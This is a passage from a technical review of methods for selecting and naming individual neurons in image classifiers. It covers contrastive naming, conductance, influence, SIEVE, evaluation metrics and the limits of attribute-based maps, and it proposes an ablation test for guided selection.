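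$$\mathbf{v}(\gamma) = \boldsymbol{\phi}^+ - \gamma\,\langle \boldsymbol{\phi}^+, \boldsymbol{\phi}^- \rangle\, \boldsymbol{\phi}^-$$

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, one for cartons and one for cats. The top image is (0.6, 0.8) and the contrasting image is (0, 1). Without subtraction, the cat entry is larger. With $\gamma = 1$ the result is (0.6, 0), and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is (0.6, 0.4), so the carton entry is larger in both cases. The method then averages these vectors over the top images, giving more weight to stronger activations, and chooses the name closest to the average.

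Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures of the names given to 200 neurons of a ResNet-50 and measured each neuron's activation on the pictures of its name, as a share of its maximum. Activation averaged 34.4% for their method at full strength, 31.1% for CLIP-Dissect and 28.2% for SemanticLens. Adding names that a vision-language model proposed after seeing both the top and the contrasting images raised the averages to 41.2%, 38.9% and 34.1%. On ResNet-101, the methods differed by less than the uncertainty in the averages.

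Subtracting too much can remove the concept itself. In one example from outside the convolutional networks, the top images showed elephants and the contrasting images showed other animals in similar places. Full subtraction removed so much of the animal concept that the name became "elephant tree", which is a plant. Subtracting at half strength gave "African elephant".

### Medical images

The problem is worse in medicine, where the images in a dataset can all look much alike. Bouanani and colleagues tried their method on photographs of skin lesions, using an image-text model trained on such pictures. They named 64 features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features aren't convolutional channels, but the naming procedure is the same. The scores are correlations between each feature's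 activation and how well another dermatology model thinks the name fits:

| Method | Starting vocabulary | With names proposed from top images | With names proposed from top and contrasting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| SemanticLens | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Contrastive, full strength | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Contrastive, half strength | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Full subtraction did worse than CLIP-Dissect in every column. The average similarity between top and contrasting images was 0.96, so subtracting what they shared also removed most of the useful information. Subtracting at half strength scored best with the full set of names, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was about the size of the standard error. The contrast clearly helped in one example, where other methods named a feature after the close-up technique used for the photographs, while the contrastive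 method named it "longitudinal nail streaks".

Dreyer and colleagues went on to remove neurons from a medical classifier, a VGG-16 trained to recognise melanoma. They used a skin-lesion version of CLIP to look for neurons that respond to things a diagnosis shouldn't depend on. They found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin, and the last two contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma". They then removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but the network remained sensitive to the same distractions. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20 points. Retraining on pictures with artificial rulers, plasters and tints worked much better. The search evidently found some of the neurons involved, but others must carry much the same information.

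The names are also less reliable when they depend on technical terms. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) applied the CLIP-Dissect procedure to a convolutional network for mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. They replaced CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, which was trained on mammograms and radiology reports, and drew up 763 concepts with the help of two radiologists. The five best names for neuron 242 all contained "calcification", and its top five images all showed calcifications (small deposits of calcium). But a radiologist could confirm only three of the five names. One of the other two was "stable calcification", which nobody can judge from a single image because "stable" means unchanged between examinations.

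The same thing happened with neuron 451, whose names included "peri-implant fluid", which isn't visible on a mammogram. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the match rests on the keyword "implant" and not on the whole phrase. Four of this neuron's top five images contained implants, but so did half of the 84 images in the test, so five images chosen at random would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time.

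They also report that the mammogram network matched more medical concepts than a network trained on ImageNet, which matched terms like "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". In their main comparison, the naming model changed along with the network, so we can't tell which was responsible. The ImageNet network may lack neurons for medical concepts, or its naming model may have failed to recognise them.

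## Does guided selection beat unguided selection?

Guided selection could be better than unguided selection in three ways. The chosen neurons might have more effect on the network's output, their names might describe more accurately what they respond to, or they might help people understand the network better. Success in one of these doesn't guarantee success in the others. Neuron B in the woodpecker example, for instance, has an accurate name but no effect on the woodpecker score.

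### What each study compared

To show that guidance helps, a study has to compare guided choice with some other way of choosing neurons. Few of the studies described so far did this:

| Study | What it tested | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues (NIWT) | accuracy on unseen classes | other zero-shot methods, but no other neurons |
| Zhou and colleagues | whether concept scores predict which class depends on a neuron | two unguided scores |
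| Bau and colleagues (church generator) | trees left after removing 20 tree neurons | another ranking that also uses tree labels |
| Wang and colleagues (HINT) | locating birds with selected neurons | random neurons |
| Dong and colleagues | captions after raising a topic's neurons | captions before the change |
| Hernandez and colleagues (MILAN) | accuracy after deleting neurons for writing | deletion in the same order, ignoring descriptions |
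| Dreyer and colleagues (SemanticLens) | a melanoma classifier after deleting neurons for distractions | the original classifier and a retrained one |
| Oikarinen and Weng (CLIP-Dissect) | names of final-layer neurons | other naming methods |
| Dalal and colleagues (concept induction) | whether new pictures of a label activate its neuron | pictures of other labels, and other naming methods |

Only Zhou et al. and Hernandez et al. compared guided selection with an unguided score that measures something about the network. Zhou et al. found that concept scores did no better than the unguided ones, but Hernandez et al. found that descriptions clearly helped, with a gain of 3 to 5 percentage points compared with less than one for the unguided score.

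The difference may arise because Hernandez and colleagues' unguided ranking used accuracy on ordinary pictures, without misleading text, and so was unlikely to find the right neurons. Ranking neurons by their effect on accuracy for pictures with misleading text would have been a stronger baseline. Guidance may help most when people can describe a problem but have no pictures that show it.

None of the studies in the table tested whether people understand the network better. A study could test this by showing people the chosen neurons and asking them to predict the network's answers on new pictures.

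### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, argue against starting from human concepts. A network may represent images differently than people do, so a search for neurons that match our concepts could miss some of what it relies on. They prefer to rank the network's own filters, and accept that the explanations may be less intuitive.

Their score, conductance, compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from one to the other and adds up the neuron's effect on the class score along the way:

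$$\text{Cond}^{n}(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial o_c}{\partial a^n}\,\frac{\partial a^n}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and both derivatives are taken at the point $x'+t(x-x')$. The first measures how the neuron affects the score, and the second measures how the pixel affects the neuron. The conductance of a channel is the sum of the conductances at its positions.

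A layer's conductances add up to the difference between the class scores of the two images. In the woodpecker network, if no neuron is active on a black image, the conductances are 2.0, 0, 2.4 and 0, the same as the points each neuron adds. The average gradients, by contrast, do not change when neuron C is inactive.

Conductance also works where the gradient is zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is twice the brightness of a pixel, and the class score equals the activation up to a maximum of 1. At a brightness of 1, the activation is 2 and the score is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero. But the score rose from 0 to 1 as the brightness increased from 0 to 1, so the conductance is 1.

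Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an ImageNet classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and removed them one at a time. The correlation between conductance and the drop in class score was 0.79. When they repeated the test with other measures, the correlation was 0.07 for activation, 0.49 for internal influence (the average gradient along the same path) and 0.92 for the gradient multiplied by the activation.

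The product of gradient and activation agreed with ablation better than conductance did. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. That is fair, but it also means the test can't show that conductance is the better score.

They then removed several filters at once. On average, they had to remove 3.7 high-conductance filters to change the predicted class, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for just 5 images. This is strong evidence that conductance finds filters that matter, though the comparison leaves out the closest alternative, the product of gradient and activation.

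Their last test asked whether the chosen filters can tell classes apart. They took four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five breeds of dog, selected filters by their total score on the training images, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would give 20%:

| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
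|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance leads by 12 points with five filters and by about 3 with twenty. None of the four scores uses attributes or captions. The test could easily include a guided ranking and a random one.

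### Influence on a class

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, rank neurons by their average gradient over a chosen set of images:

$$\chi_n(f,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial a^n}\right]$$

The user chooses both the images $P$ and the quantity $f$. If $P$ is all photographs of pelicans and $f$ is the pelican score, the result is much like the gradient importance in NIWT, averaged over the class. $f$ can also be the difference between two scores. When it was the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential channel in one layer of VGG-16 responded mostly to the car's roof. This result came from the gradient without an attribute table, though such a table might also have pointed to the roof.

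To check the ranking, Leino and colleagues built small "experts" for single classes. They kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and set the rest to zero. Across five random classes, the original network recognised 46% of the images on average. Experts chosen by influence recognised 81%, and experts chosen by activation 57%, all without false alarms. The best influence experts kept less than a quarter of the layer's neurons. Keeping as little as 1% by influence was enough to match the original network, while activation experts of that size recognised none of the images.

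Some of the rise from 46% to 81% probably comes from removing neurons that supported competing classes, and the researchers also picked the expert sizes that gave the best results. The advantage over selecting neurons by activation is more convincing, because the experts selected that way got the same treatment. It supports the point made with neuron B, that a very active neuron may contribute nothing to the answer.

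The two groups disagree about whether importance scores should add up to the change in output. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat this as a basic requirement and object that influence can have the wrong sign. In one of their examples, a neuron's activation falls from 0 to −1 and the output falls with it, but the neuron's influence is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, so there is no reason for it to add up.

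Both positions are reasonable. Increasing that neuron's activation would raise the output, so its sensitivity is positive, but its contribution to this output is negative. The contribution seems more useful for explaining one photograph, and the sensitivity for predicting the effect of a small change. Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested influence along a path from a black image, whereas the experts used it on real photographs of a class, so the poor results in the first paper don't contradict the good results in the second.

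### Ranking first and naming afterwards

*Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah and colleagues, 2017) uses attributes only after choosing the neurons. It ranks neurons by the sum or variance of their activations or weights, then traces each top neuron back to a patch of the image. A separate classifier, trained on about 80 cropped examples of each label, labels the patch as, say, an eye, a paw or "none".

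They tested APPLE on 360 photographs of polar bears, dogs and people, taking five neurons from each of three layers of VGG-16. Unlike most of the studies above, theirs included random neurons:

| Ranking | Patches that include the animal or person | Correct first label | Correct label among first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 0.91 | 0.610 | 0.810 |
| Variance of weights | 0.92 | 0.632 | 0.784 |
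| Sum of activations | 0.93 | 0.697 | 0.832 |
| Variance of activations | 0.91 | 0.641 | 0.871 |
| Random | 0.54 | 0.614 | 0.782 |

The ranking clearly helps to find neurons that respond to the animal instead of the background, but it improves the accuracy of their names much less. Konam and colleagues point out that "none" counts as a correct label for a patch of background, so randomly chosen neurons can score well without responding to the animal. A name's accuracy may therefore be a poor measure of whether a neuron was worth choosing.

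None of the four rankings uses the class score, so they don't measure a neuron's effect on the decision. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) came closer in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, where they ranked neurons by how strongly their activation correlated with the network's output across 50 slightly noisy copies of a photograph. A second ranking favoured neurons whose activation stayed steady across the copies. With five patches per layer, 96% of the steady neurons' patches included the person, compared with 93% for the correlation ranking and 91–94% for APPLE's rankings. These differences mean little because the test used only five images and no randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

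A much more recent method, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, also leaves naming until last. It builds a small model that imitates a larger "teacher" using only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, it finds the feature that best explains what the small model still gets wrong. If $R$ is the difference between the teacher's outputs and the best linear fit from the features chosen so far, and $\mathbf{c}_j$ lists feature $j$'s activations over all images, the score is

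$$s_j=\frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j^{\top}R\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_j\rVert}$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An exact copy of a feature already chosen scores zero, because the fit has used up everything that feature can explain. This weakens one argument for guidance, since it avoids redundant choices without any attributes.

On average over six image datasets, the full procedure needed 145 features and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. Random selection needed 231 and fell 2.1 points short. Naming 145 features takes much less work than naming thousands. However, Stammer and colleagues warn that if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the small model will copy it. People need domain knowledge to notice the shortcut, even if they don't need it to choose the features. These features aren't convolutional channels, and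 the ablation didn't test guided selection.

### Names that pass their own test

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents SIEVE, a method that chooses neurons by how they respond, names them, and then tests each name. Ji and colleagues worked mainly on the second-to-last layer. They select neurons because some may be redundant or have no clear function.

SIEVE divides each neuron's 99th-percentile activation by its median and keeps the neuron if the ratio is at least 10. A neuron with a 99th percentile of 2 passes if its median is 0.1 (a ratio of 20) but fails if its median is 0.5 (a ratio of 4). For each neuron it keeps, SIEVE takes the top 20 images, crops the most active regions and groups similar patches, since a polysemantic neuron may need several names. It then uses CLIP to choose the two best names for each group from a fixed list.

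SIEVE tests a neuron's name by having an image generator make pictures of what the name describes. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do. For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, the name "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and a name about small round whiskers had a rate of 0.26, so SIEVE would keep the first and drop the second.

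On ResNet-50, SIEVE's names had an average rate of 86.3%. CLIP-Dissect reached 57.9% with the same list of words, and the other methods reached between 45% and 51%. SIEVE's lead was about as large on a scene classifier.

Much of this lead could come from how Ji and colleagues calculate the average. They compute the mean rate of all the names, discard every name below it, and report the mean of the rest. Suppose six names have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.57, and discarding the three names below it raises the mean to 0.80. This procedure raises any method's score unless all its names have the same rate.

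Ji and colleagues' own ablation gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Removing the verification step lowered the rate to 72.9%, so verification accounts for about 13 of the 28 points by which SIEVE leads CLIP-Dissect. Removing the selection step instead lowered the rate to 77.9%, and removing the grouping step lowered it to 81.5%.

Part of those 15 points may come from selecting neurons with sharp preferences, which are probably easier to name. But raising the minimum ratio from 4 to 12 changed the result by less than one point, which suggests that the exact strictness of the selection matters little. A fair comparison would apply the same two filters to CLIP-Dissect's names and report how many neurons still have a name.

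In the final layer, where the correct names are known, SIEVE had almost no advantage over CLIP-Dissect. SIEVE's names scored 0.791 and 0.455 on two measures of similarity to the true class names, while CLIP-Dissect's scored 0.794 and 0.454 with its better word list.

Discarding bad names is still useful, because a reader is better off with no name than with a wrong one. But SIEVE doesn't show that the neurons it selects matter more to the network. Neuron B could pass with a high ratio and an accurate name. The evidence on this point is an example in which removing a neuron for cats' eyes mainly hurt accuracy on cats.

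### Scores that can't tell a good name from a bad one

The choice of score can decide which method wins. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds only to the three pets.

Oikarinen and colleagues define recall as the share of the neuron's active pictures that fit the name. Both "animal" and "pet" score 1 on recall, because all three pets are animals. They define precision as the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the neuron, and "dog" scores 1 on this measure, as does "pet". IoU ranks "pet" highest, with a score of 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

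They turned this into two tests. One deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The other adds wrong labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases. They applied the tests to 18 scores, using image and language models, and these are some of the results:

| Score | Neurons whose score fell with missing labels (%) | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels (%) |
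|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 99.99 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |

Only five scores passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve. The others usually failed because most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 100,000 images, and a name fits those 10 and 10 others. The name's plain accuracy is 99.99%, almost the same as a perfect name's, but its IoU is only 0.5.

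These results affect several of the comparisons above. When people judge a name against a neuron's most activating images, as they did for CLIP-Dissect, their judgments measure something close to recall and can't show that a name is too broad. LINE beat other methods on the inverse AUC in the table, which favours names that are too narrow. Its results were mixed on correlation, which passes both tests.

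SIEVE's activation rate has the same form as precision. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of pugs will activate it about as reliably as pictures of dogs in general, so "pug" can score as high as "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues say tests on generated pictures generally have this weakness. The generator's prompt is the only label, so a picture made from a different prompt doesn't count as a dog even if it shows one.

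A score that fails one of these tests can still be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each score separates correct from incorrect names for neurons whose function is known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision did almost as well as IoU in practice, at least with complete labels. A high activation rate is some evidence for a name, but a second check is needed to catch names that are too narrow.

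### Asking people about all the images

Measuring correlation with human judgements is expensive, because people have to say whether the concept appears in each image, including thousands that don't activate the neuron. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lowers the cost by showing workers mostly images that activate the neuron and that an image-text model predicts might contain the concept. It corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting the images, so one that is ten times as likely to appear as under random sampling counts a tenth as much. It also combines the workers' answers with the model's prediction, since workers were wrong about 13% of the time. Together these steps cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

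The study compared five methods for naming neurons, using 100 random neurons in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The other three methods, two of which use large language models to write their descriptions, had about 0.12.

A correlation of 0.19 means that the name accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the neuron's activation. CLIP-Dissect's names for ResNet-50 had correlations of 0.15 to 0.18, depending on how the researchers combined the answers. Yet in Ji and colleagues' test, 57.9% of the pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's names strongly activated their neurons in a ResNet-50. Both results can be true, because a typical picture of the concept may activate the neuron strongly even if most of the neuron's ordinary activity is unrelated to the concept.

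Linear Explanations probably did best because it fits a neuron's whole range of activations, while most of the other methods use only the top images. The workers judged what was in the pictures, not what the network would do, so the study measures how accurate the names are. Because the neurons were chosen at random, it also shows how poor the average name is without selection. Running the same study on neurons that had passed a filter like SIEVE's would show how much selection improves the names.

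### When a good classifier hides a poor ranking

The HINT and conductance studies both used a small classifier to judge the chosen neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, show two ways this can mislead. They ranked the 768 neurons in several layers of M-BERT, a multilingual language model, by their relevance to grammatical properties such as tense or gender. All three ranking methods use labelled words, so the selection is guided. One method, from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), ranks neurons by their weights in a trained linear classifier. That paper also proposes an unguided ranking based on correlations between the neurons of several networks.

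Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking with two kinds of classifier, along with random rankings and reversed ones that put the worst neurons first. In about half of the 156 cases, one classifier did better with random or reversed neurons than the other did with its own best neurons. A study that changed both the classifier and the ranking could therefore mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. HINT's random control and the conductance table avoid this problem because the classifier stays the same.

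The second problem affects both. A classifier can find information in neurons that the network itself doesn't use. To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the chosen neurons and looked at the words the model predicted. They moved each neuron from its average for one value of the property, $q_n(z)$, towards its average for another, $q_n(z')$:

$$h_n \leftarrow h_n + \alpha_n\bigl(q_n(z')-q_n(z)\bigr)$$

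where $h_n$ is the neuron's activation and $\alpha_n$ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. For tense, a successful change turns "makes" into "made" and not into "prepared". With 50 neurons chosen for Spanish gender, 37% of the predictions became the same word with a different gender. Random neurons had little effect, and reversed rankings had none.

This is good evidence that labels can help find neurons that affect the output, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The best-performing ranking, Probeless, orders neurons by the difference between their averages, and the same difference sets how far each neuron moves. Its top neurons therefore move the most, and its bottom neurons hardly move. Changing every neuron by the same share of its normal range would remove this advantage.

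Ablation had little effect in these models. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in only 1% of predictions, and removing the neurons ranked worst sometimes had a larger effect than removing those ranked best. Single neurons clearly matter more in the image classifiers that Zhou and colleagues studied, but testing by ablation alone could still miss real differences between rankings.

### A decisive test

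A direct test of guided selection would take equal numbers of neurons from the same layer, choose them in four ways and remove them. A VGG-16 fine-tuned on CUB would do. For each bird species, the researcher would choose ten channels of conv5_3:

- by domain knowledge, using NIWT's map from the species' attributes to importances
- by the average gradient of the species' score on training photographs
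- at random, with many repeated draws
- by the same kind of map, trained and used with attributes shuffled between species

The measure would be the loss of accuracy on held-out photographs of that species, minus the average loss on other species. Subtracting the second loss matters because removing a channel that responds to all birds would hurt every species. Suppose accuracy on a woodpecker is 80% at first and other species are unaffected, with these invented results:

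| How the ten neurons were chosen | Accuracy after removal (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 45 | 35 |
| Attributes | 55 | 25 |
| Shuffled attributes | 60 | 20 |
| Random | 78 | 2 |

Attributes beat random choice by 23 points here, but shuffled attributes beat it by 18, so only 5 points depend on having the right description. The other 18 would come from the map having learned which channels tend to matter for any species.

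The map must not train on the species it is tested on. With 312 attributes and at most 150 species, a linear map could learn the right importances for nearly every training species even from shuffled descriptions, by memorising them. The researcher should therefore leave a few species out of the map's training, but not out of the network's, and repeat this until every species has been left out.

Selecting by gradient would probably work better for a single class, since the gradient is computed directly from the class score and attributes aren't. Guided selection has a better chance with groups of neurons, because the ten channels with the largest gradients may all do the same job. A combined method, such as selecting the channel with the largest gradient for each attribute, would also be worth testing. Given Antverg and Belinkov's results, the researcher should also try replacing activations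 with their averages instead of zero, and measure how much accuracy remains when only the ten channels are kept.

None of the studies in the first table ran this test, and neither did the work on conductance, influence, APPLE or SIEVE. Antverg and Belinkov came closest. They included random and reversed rankings and measured the effect on the output, but they studied language models and did not include a gradient ranking or shuffled labels. The test would require only existing data and methods, namely CUB, a trained network and NIWT's map.

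## What do labelled concepts miss?

NIWT learns its map from descriptions of whole classes, but looking up the neurons for "red crown" uses a single column of that map. The training data may not determine that column. This follows from the algebra of linear maps, though only an experiment could show how much harm it does.

### Attributes that always occur together

Suppose that every seen bird with a red crown also has spotted wings, and that no other seen bird has either. The predictions for these birds always contain the sum of the two columns. Training can therefore determine the sum, but not how much of it belongs to each attribute. With three neurons, these two maps fit the seen birds equally well:

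| | Column for "red crown" | Column for "spotted wings" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | (0.8, 0.1, 0) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.2, 0.6) |
| Map B | (0.1, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (1.0, 0.2, 0.6) |

For a new species with a red crown and plain wings, map A ranks neuron 1 first and map B ranks neuron 3 first. In practice, gradient-based training would adjust both columns identically, because the two attributes have the same value in every description. If the columns start close to zero, both end up near (0.5, 0.1, 0.3), and the same neurons seem to belong to both attributes.

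Less obvious combinations cause the same problem. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a list with one number per attribute, chosen so that $\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{k}_c = 0$ for every seen class $c$. Then for any list $\mathbf{v}$ with one number per neuron,

$$(W_{K \to a} + \mathbf{v}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top})\,\mathbf{k}_c = W_{K \to a}\,\mathbf{k}_c + \mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{k}_c) = W_{K \to a}\,\mathbf{k}_c$$

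Adding $\mathbf{v}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}$ changes the columns of the map but none of its predictions for seen classes. In the bird example, $\mathbf{d}$ is 1 for "red crown", −1 for "spotted wings" and 0 for everything else. AWA2's 40 seen classes give 40 equations for the 85 numbers in $\mathbf{d}$, so the training data leave the map undetermined in at least 45 independent directions of attribute space. Xian and colleagues' split of CUB has 312 attributes and 150 seen species, which leaves at least 162 such directions. Because Selvaraju and colleagues kept five seen classes out of the map's training, the minimums for NIWT are 50 and 167.

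Single attributes suffer more from this than whole descriptions do. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of a description that the seen classes can reproduce, and let $\mathbf{e}_m$ be a description with a one for attribute $m$ and zeros elsewhere. Averaged over all 85 attributes,

$$\frac{1}{85}\sum_{m=1}^{85} \lVert P\,\mathbf{e}_m \rVert^2 = \frac{\operatorname{rank}(P)}{85} \le \frac{40}{85} \approx 0.47$$

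Measured by squared length, more than half of the average single attribute lies where the seen animals give no information. On CUB, the seen classes can cover at most 150/312, or 0.48, of the average attribute. The seen animals can cover much more of an unseen animal's full description, because most animals share most of their attributes with others.

The cosine loss adds another ambiguity, because it ignores the length of each prediction. Suppose the predictions for two seen animals are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new animal whose description is halfway between theirs gets (0.5, 0.5). If the map doubled the first prediction to (2, 0), the loss would stay the same, but the new animal would get (1, 0.5) and its two neurons would no longer tie.

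The best reply is that the map's predictions for held-out classes have a rank correlation of 0.2 to 0.5, which would be unlikely if the undetermined directions dominated. But those tests used whole descriptions, so they support choosing neurons for a new species more than choosing neurons for a single attribute such as "red crown".

Naming a neuron also requires the backward map to extrapolate, because the input is then a one-hot vector, which is very unlike the map's training inputs. If all 512 importances in a training vector had the same size, its cosine with a one-hot vector would be $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044, so the two vectors would be almost at right angles. The training target is also the same for every photograph of a species, so the map learns to ignore differences in importance between photographs of the same species, even though some of those differences may be the best clue to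 what a single neuron does.

### One description for every photograph

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that class descriptions can attach an attribute to the wrong part of a bird. They studied concept bottleneck models, which predict a score for each attribute and then predict the species from those scores. Researchers usually train these models on 112 of CUB's attributes and give all photographs of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote.

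These shared labels agree with the labels for individual photographs on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Keeping only the labels that annotators were most certain of raises the figure only to 84%. Some labels disagree because a leg or tail is hidden, and others because males and females of a species look different. A network can also score perfectly on the shared labels by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes, without detecting any of those attributes in the photograph.

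Saralajew and colleagues built a version in which each attribute's score depends on one small patch of the image, so that they could see where the evidence came from. When trained on the shared labels, it used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. The head presumably identifies the species well, and the shared labels don't require the model to use other parts. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) likewise cites a finding that such models tend to learn combinations of concepts from the training data.

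NIWT starts from neuron importances that have already been computed instead of training attribute detectors, but its descriptions have the same weakness. It could link a neuron that responds to heads with a wing colour.

CUB, unlike AWA2, has labels for individual photographs, and training the map on them might help. This would provide up to 7,057 different descriptions instead of 150, which might be enough to separate most attributes. The labels would be noisier, though, since only one worker annotated each photograph, and workers sometimes marked parts that were out of view. Importances also vary little between photographs of the same species, so the extra descriptions may have little to explain.

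### Different probe images, different names

Methods that compare neurons with labelled images avoid the map, but their results depend on the images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection twice to the same ResNet-18 scene classifier. They used 19,733 images from ADE20K the first time and 10,103 from PASCAL the second. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names:

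| Neuron | Name from ADE20K | IoU | Name from PASCAL | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The names for neurons 9 and 435 are compatible, but those for the other three are not. Neuron 239 may respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether neurons respond to both concepts in this way, and found that the concept from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 minimum on the other.

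Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. A simple method that predicts the network's answer from labelled objects explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and ice rinks when it used ADE20K, but by playthings and roads when it used PASCAL. The datasets contain different things in different proportions. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of PASCAL's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's.

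Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. That makes sense for explaining how the network behaves on its usual inputs, but few datasets have both suitable images and detailed labels. An easier safeguard would be to name neurons using two datasets separately and keep only the names that are compatible, which would leave roughly half of the 123.

They also question whether networks build their answers from the labelled concepts. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, those objects should be easier to learn than "bathroom". To test this, they trained linear classifiers for the concepts and measured how well these ranked images with a concept above images without it, adjusting for how common the concept was. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for toilets and 18.8% for showers. Across the Broden labels,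 the median concept scored 7.6% and the median scene class 37.5%. On CUB, the corresponding scores were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts, because a whole network was trained to recognise the scene classes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on fixed features. CUB's noisy labels also limit how high any attribute can score. A network might also detect a showerhead imperfectly and still use it along with other evidence. Still, the results rule out the assumption that a labelled object is necessarily simpler than the class it explains.

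### How many concepts can people use?

Even an accurate list of concepts is of little use if it's too long. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online workers to mark which listed concepts appeared in a photograph. The workers then had to work out which of four classes the network had predicted, using class scores that changed with their answers. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead:

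| Explanation | Concepts recognised (%) | Seconds per image | Correct prediction of the network's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

For the three concept groups, the last column uses the class that scored highest based on the workers' own answers. Concepts gave little advantage over example pictures, which took less time. Workers also differed widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

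Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on workers' preferences. In their study, 82% of workers chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Workers' predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8, so understanding doesn't drop sharply at any particular number. Still, they missed more than two-fifths of the concepts present when the list had 32 entries, and would presumably struggle with CUB's 312 attributes or Broden's nearly 1,200 concepts. This is a good reason to select neurons and concepts, though it doesn't support any particular method of selecting them.

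### Several concepts in one neuron

A single name can be too narrow even when the probe images are suitable. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection to names that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten with the highest IoU, combines each with further concepts, and again keeps the best ten.

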